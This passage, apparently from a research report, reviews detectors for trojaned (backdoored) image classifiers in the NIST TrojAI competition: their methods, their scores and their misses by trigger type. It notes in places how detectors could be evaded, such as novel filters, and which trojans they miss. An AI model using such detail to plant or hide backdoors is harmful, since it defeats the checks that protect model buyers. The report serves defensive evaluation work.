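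Their detector therefore pastes squares of nine sizes and random colors onto the clean pictures and counts how often the label changes. Testing one random color exposed a trojaned model 54% of the time, so testing four would expose about 96% of trojaned models if the attempts are independent. Testing more colors also gave clean models more chances to be wrongly flagged, and detection accuracy peaked at four colors.

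For filters, the detector tries all five that NIST used. On small samples from Round 3, this gave an ROC-AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for polygons. But the filter result depends on knowing the list, and an attacker could evade detection by designing a new filter. The method also comes close to trying every possible trigger, which the program's call for proposals had ruled out. Round 4's conditional triggers would cause further problems, since a square in the wrong color or place would have no effect.

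The search was also slow. Zhang and colleagues report 372,120 seconds for 288 test models, or about 21.5 minutes each. That is more than twice the average of 10 minutes per model that Round 3 allowed under the 48-hour limit Shen and colleagues give. The limit announced at the start was 36 hours.

### Trojan signatures in the weights

The method in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) takes the least computation. It uses no pictures, only the weights in the model's last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. To get a class's score, the model multiplies that row by the features it has computed from a picture and adds up the results.

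During training, each row grows toward the features of pictures with its label. For most classes, those pictures all show the same sign. But if a universal trigger has target *t*, the pictures labeled *t* include signs of every class, with most of their own features still visible. Row *t* therefore grows toward the features of all the classes. Since features in most image classifiers are never negative, the row's average weight should be unusually high.

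The test computes the average of each row and then

*Q* = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

This is Dixon's *Q*, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample. With eight classes, a *Q* above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The test compares rows within one model, so it does not depend on two models having similar weights. NIST's random starting points made such similarity unlikely.

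Fields and colleagues tested it on 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI models. For polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of trojans and raised false alarms on 3.8% of clean models. The filter results are less certain because, at a false-alarm rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16.3% in its table. The table seems more likely to be right, since the researchers also found that more of the filter trojans had low *Q* values.

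The method assumes a universal trigger. If the trigger works on only one source class, row *t* gains the features of just one extra class, and its average may not stand out. A smaller share of poisoned training data should also weaken the signal. The correlation between that share and *Q* was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

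## How accurate were the detectors, and which trojans did they miss?

In all four rounds, the best detectors had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9, meaning that they rated a random trojaned model more likely to be trojaned than a random clean one about nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues report that most teams in Round 2 could not get above 0.80.

### Scores by round and team

In the table, "Purdue" is the Purdue-Rutgers team, which competed with the contractor Perspecta, and "IUB" is a team from Indiana University Bloomington. The test scores come from the program's final report and cover detectors that used trigger inversion. To pass, a detector needed a cross-entropy below 0.3465.

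| Round | Team | Test ROC-AUC | Test cross-entropy | Holdout ROC-AUC | Holdout cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IceTorch | – | – | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 1 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 1 | trojaicy | – | – | 0.895 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Cassandra-XF | – | – | 0.895 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 2 | SRI | 0.88 | 0.47 | – | – |
| 2 | IUB | 0.71 | 6.19 | – | – |
| 3 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
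| 3 | SRI | 0.91 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 3 | IUB | 0.65 | 1.54 | – | – |
| 4 | Purdue | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 4 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 | – | – |
| 4 | IUB | 0.61 | 1.35 | – | – |

The Round 1 holdout scores are from NIST, and the later ones are from the Purdue team's own notes on its submissions. *EX-RAY*'s lead author, Yingqi Liu, has published the team's code for all four rounds.

Purdue had a passing score on the holdout set in every round except the second. Its notes list a cross-entropy of 0.32 on the test set for its second-round submission, slightly better than the final report's figure, but 0.38 on the holdout set. This could be a sign of overfitting, but each set had only 144 models, so a difference of 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

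IUB's cross-entropy of 6.19 in Round 2 shows how much overconfidence can worsen a detector's score. Its ROC-AUC of 0.71 was well above chance, but its cross-entropy was far worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. Suppose a detector outputs only two probabilities, one for models it judges trojaned and one for models it judges clean. With an ROC-AUC of 0.71, it would be wrong about 29% of the models in an evenly split set. To average 6.19, it would have to assign the correct answer a probability of less than one in a billion each time it was wrong. The same detector could have scored 0.60 by outputting 0.71 and 0.29 instead.

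In Round 4, SRI had a higher ROC-AUC than Purdue, but Purdue ranked ahead because the leaderboard used cross-entropy, and Purdue's was lower. Two Purdue methods, K-Arm and ABS with EX-RAY, often competed for the top places. Shen and colleagues report that K-Arm ranked first on the test sets of Rounds 1 and 3 and second in Rounds 2 and 4. Liu and colleagues report that ABS with EX-RAY ranked first in Rounds 2 and 4 and second in Round 3. K-Arm narrowly missed the pass mark in Round 2, with a score of 0.35.

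### How precise the scores were

NIST's 95% confidence intervals for the Round 1 holdout set ranged from ±0.08 to ±0.13. The intervals for both IceTorch entries were entirely below the pass mark. Purdue's interval ran from 0.16 to 0.40, so its true average could have been on either side of the mark. The same was true of the two containers that did not meet it.

Larger test sets made the later scores more precise. If the penalties varied about as much from model to model as they had in Round 1, the margin of error with 288 models would be roughly ±0.05 to ±0.08, still wider than the range of Purdue's test scores, from 0.30 to 0.34. By a standard approximation, an ROC-AUC of 0.90 on 288 models has a margin of about ±0.04, so SRI's lead of 0.03 in Round 4 may not reflect a real difference.

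The two mislabeled models in the Round 1 test set are another reason not to read much into small changes. Purdue did slightly better on the holdout set, which had no such errors, and the wrong labels may account for the difference.

### Why flat scores don't mean equal difficulty

Purdue's ROC-AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 on the test sets, although NIST added filters, class-specific triggers, adversarial training and conditional triggers. Each round came with its own labeled training set, which the teams used to redesign and retune their detectors before submitting them. Because both the detectors and the models changed between rounds, the steady scores don't show whether NIST's changes made trojans harder to detect.

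To separate the two, the program's test team later ran the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. Purdue's Round 2 detectors did well on Round 2 models, worked slightly on Round 3 models and did poorly on Round 4 models. Several of Purdue's Round 3 detectors still worked on Round 2 models, but none worked well on Round 4 models. A strong Round 3 detector from the ARM-UCSD team did poorly on models from Rounds 2 and 4.

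The Round 4 detectors varied in how well they worked on models from earlier rounds. Some of Purdue's also did well on Round 2 models and reasonably well on Round 3, which the test team took as a sign that the program was producing more general tools. SRI's did well on Round 4 but poorly on the two earlier rounds, even though the trojans in those rounds were easier.

The Purdue-Rutgers researchers also submitted ABS, the search behind EX-RAY, without their newer additions. In tests by Shen and colleagues, its ROC-AUC was 0.70 in Round 1 and 0.48 in Round 4, which is no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues measured 0.74 in Round 2, 0.82 in Round 3 and 0.55 in Round 4. Adding EX-RAY raised those scores to 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. Better filtering of false alarms seems to have offset most of the added difficulty. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four rounds.

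This supports the warning in NIST's leaderboard guide that a score applies only to the data set the detector was tested on. It also matters to the buyer in TrojAI's scenario, who doesn't have a thousand labeled models from the same attacker to retune a detector with.

Overfitting within a round was a smaller problem. The test team compared Round 4 submissions on the training, test and holdout sets. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and passed. The test team found no sign that test scores were much better than holdout scores among the submissions it examined, so repeated leaderboard entries do not appear to have inflated the test scores.

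### Misses by trigger type

An ROC-AUC of 0.90 leaves room for many missed trojans. Liu and colleagues counted what ABS with EX-RAY caught in the training sets, separately for each type of trigger:

| Round | Trigger | Trojans caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Polygon | 198 of 276 (72%) | 19 of 552 (3%) |
| 2 | Filter | 204 of 276 (74%) | 32 of 552 (6%) |
| 3 | Polygon | 200 of 252 (79%) | 46 of 504 (9%) |
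| 3 | Filter | 149 of 252 (59%) | 39 of 504 (8%) |
| 4 | Polygon | 105 of 143 (73%) | 53 of 504 (11%) |
| 4 | Filter | 242 of 361 (67%) | 46 of 504 (9%) |

The researchers set ABS to allow large triggers so that EX-RAY would have as many false alarms as possible to remove. They tuned the leaderboard version separately, so it may have had a different balance of missed trojans and false alarms. The counts still show the kind of error behind the overall scores, with one of the best systems in the competition missing between a fifth and two-fifths of the trojans in each group. Running both searches would also produce more false alarms than either column shows, unless both flagged the same clean models.

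In Round 4, the combined system missed 157 trojaned models. ABS alone had missed 36 of them, and EX-RAY rejected the triggers ABS found in the other 121. Some of those rejections were probably correct. ABS also flagged at least 70% of the clean models, so some of the triggers it found in trojaned models were probably accidental weaknesses too. When EX-RAY rejected one of these, the system still misclassified the model as clean because ABS had not found the real trojan.

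Filter triggers were harder for this system to detect than polygon triggers in Rounds 3 and 4, but not in Round 2. Adversarial training began in Round 3, but the researchers did not test whether it caused the change.

### NIST's sensitivity study of Round 4

NIST later tried to find out which properties of a model made detectors fail. It chose detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an ROC-AUC of at least 0.85 that had analyzed more than half of the models. In Round 4, 14 detectors met these criteria, ten from Purdue with an average ROC-AUC of 0.902 and four from SRI with an average of 0.912.

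The study used 288 models and 60 properties that NIST had recorded for each. Researchers dropped 28 properties that were irrelevant or nearly duplicated others. For each detector, they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about a model's properties, to imitate the detector's performance. A tree might first split the models by whether the trigger fraction is above some value, then by how many classes they have.

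To measure how much each property mattered, NIST used Shapley values. These divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. The value for a property is the average change in the prediction when that property is added to different combinations of the others. NIST ignored the sign of each value and averaged over the models, which gives an average shift in detection accuracy in percentage points:

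| Property of the model | Purdue | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fraction | 8.4 (both teams) | 8.4 (both teams) |
| Having a single trigger | 8.1 | – |
| Number of classes | 5.4 (both teams) | 5.4 (both teams) |
| Length of training | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy on triggered test pictures | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Background photographs | 0.9 (both teams) | 0.9 (both teams) |
| Architecture | 0.5 (both teams) | 0.5 (both teams) |

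The small effect of architecture is plausible. NIST had found no visible relationship between architecture and difficulty in Round 1 either, and most leading detectors were designed to work on many kinds of network. Purdue's detector probably had more trouble with one-trigger models because a second trigger gives the search another chance to succeed.

The effect of trigger fraction is harder to interpret because NIST's account contradicts itself. In discussing the results, NIST concludes that detection becomes harder as the trigger appears in more of the training data, but in the summary a few paragraphs later, it lists *lower* trigger fractions among the properties that made trojans hard to detect. The average shift is unsigned, so it doesn't show which direction is correct.

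Other evidence favors the summary. SRI's attribution method did better in Round 2 when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, and the last-layer weight test by Fields and colleagues also gave a stronger signal with more poisoning. But both methods differ from the detectors in NIST's study, so these results do not rule out the opposite effect in Round 4.

The result for the number of classes also needs care because NIST had added some special models with 75 or 95 classes to the analysis. Without them, Purdue's detectors were more sensitive to models with few classes and SRI's to models with many. NIST attributed this difference to the teams' methods rather than to any general difficulty.

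The trees matched the detectors closely, with an average F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier identifies with the share of its positive answers that are correct. But NIST did not limit the size of the trees, and it scored them on the same data it had used to build them. A large tree can memorize 288 models, so a high score on those models does not show that its rules hold for others. NIST also had not controlled properties such as rain, fog and training length, which could have varied along with something else that made detection difficult.

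### The September 2022 comparison

NIST ran another image-classification round in September 2022, the eleventh of the program, and repeated the analysis with 216 models and 96 detectors from six teams. The detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.924. This time, NIST took more care to balance the properties of the models and controlled rain and fog.

Triggers that covered only part of the image, such as polygons and a newer kind of Instagram filter, were harder to detect than filters that changed the whole image. Detection accuracy fell by more than 20% on trojaned models without a filter trigger. NIST suggested that transforming the whole image may be a poor way to avoid detection.

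This reverses the pattern in the Round 4 counts from Liu and colleagues, where filters were harder to detect. Both the detectors and the models had changed in the meantime. NIST tried to run the old detectors on the new models, which would have helped separate the two explanations, but the PyTorch software library had changed too much for the files to load.

In Round 4, trojaned models with lower accuracy had been harder to judge, but in 2022 models with higher accuracy were harder. The number of triggers no longer mattered much. Across the teams, detection accuracy was now lower for models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than for models with more (87%).

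Architecture still had little effect on accuracy on average, but its effect differed widely between teams. IUB's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet50 models but only 67% of MobileNet models. SRI's correctly classified 84% of MobileNet models and 76% of vision transformers, a newer design that had not appeared in the first four rounds. A buyer who knows only a detector's overall score could therefore misjudge how well it works on the architecture they use.

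### Later detectors on the public models

NIST released the models after each round, and researchers still use them as a benchmark. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues tested a detector called TRODO on Rounds 1 to 4 and the September 2022 round.

TRODO starts with pictures that belong to none of the model's classes, such as heavily distorted signs. A model should have little confidence in any label for them. TRODO then uses PGD, one of the two methods NIST used for adversarial training, to make small changes that raise the model's confidence as far as possible. Its score for a model *f* is the average increase

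*S* = average of [*c*(*x*\*) − *c*(*x*)]

where *c* is the highest probability that *f* gives to any class, *x* is the original picture and *x*\* is the altered one. The researchers argue that a trojan leaves "blind spots", regions where the model is confident about pictures unlike anything in its clean training data. A small change should therefore raise confidence more in a trojaned model. They set the limit on the change, and the threshold for reporting a trojan, with the help of a separate clean model. TRODO does not need labeled trojaned models or a guess about the trigger's shape.

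Mirzaei and colleagues report plain accuracy, the share of models judged correctly, which is not comparable with ROC-AUC:

| Round | TRODO | K-Arm, as listed by Mirzaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| September 2022 | 61.3% | – |

TRODO is about level with K-Arm in these figures, although the researchers describe it as far ahead of earlier methods. The K-Arm column matches the results Shen and colleagues gave for their basic version. Their best version, with pre-screening and the two-way search, correctly classified 89%, 91% and 89% of models in Rounds 2, 3 and 4.

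Even that comparison is imperfect, because Shen and colleagues left out models with filter triggers. In their Round 4 sample, 78% of the models were clean, so a detector that labeled every model clean would have come close to basic K-Arm's 82% accuracy. TRODO's accuracy of 82.8% would be more impressive on an evenly split set that included filter triggers.

TRODO took about two minutes per model in Rounds 2 to 4. Basic K-Arm took 26 minutes or more, but pre-screening had already cut that to less than three minutes, on different hardware. TRODO did worst in the September 2022 round, where it classified only 61% of models correctly. The detectors in NIST's study did much better in that round, though NIST had selected them for their good scores and their developers could learn from labeled examples.

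Another approach, from 2024, trains a linear classifier on model weights. The classifier multiplies each weight by a learned factor, adds up the results, and uses the total to classify the model as trojaned or clean. Researchers tested it on models from TrojAI and from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate 2022 competition.

Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, so their weights are hard to compare one by one. Sorting the weights within each layer removes that difference. The researchers also subtracted the weights of a reference model, which worked especially well when they put the results on a common scale. Subtraction makes the most sense when an attacker has modified a known pretrained network, because it leaves only the changes. The models in the first four image rounds did not start from a shared pretrained network.
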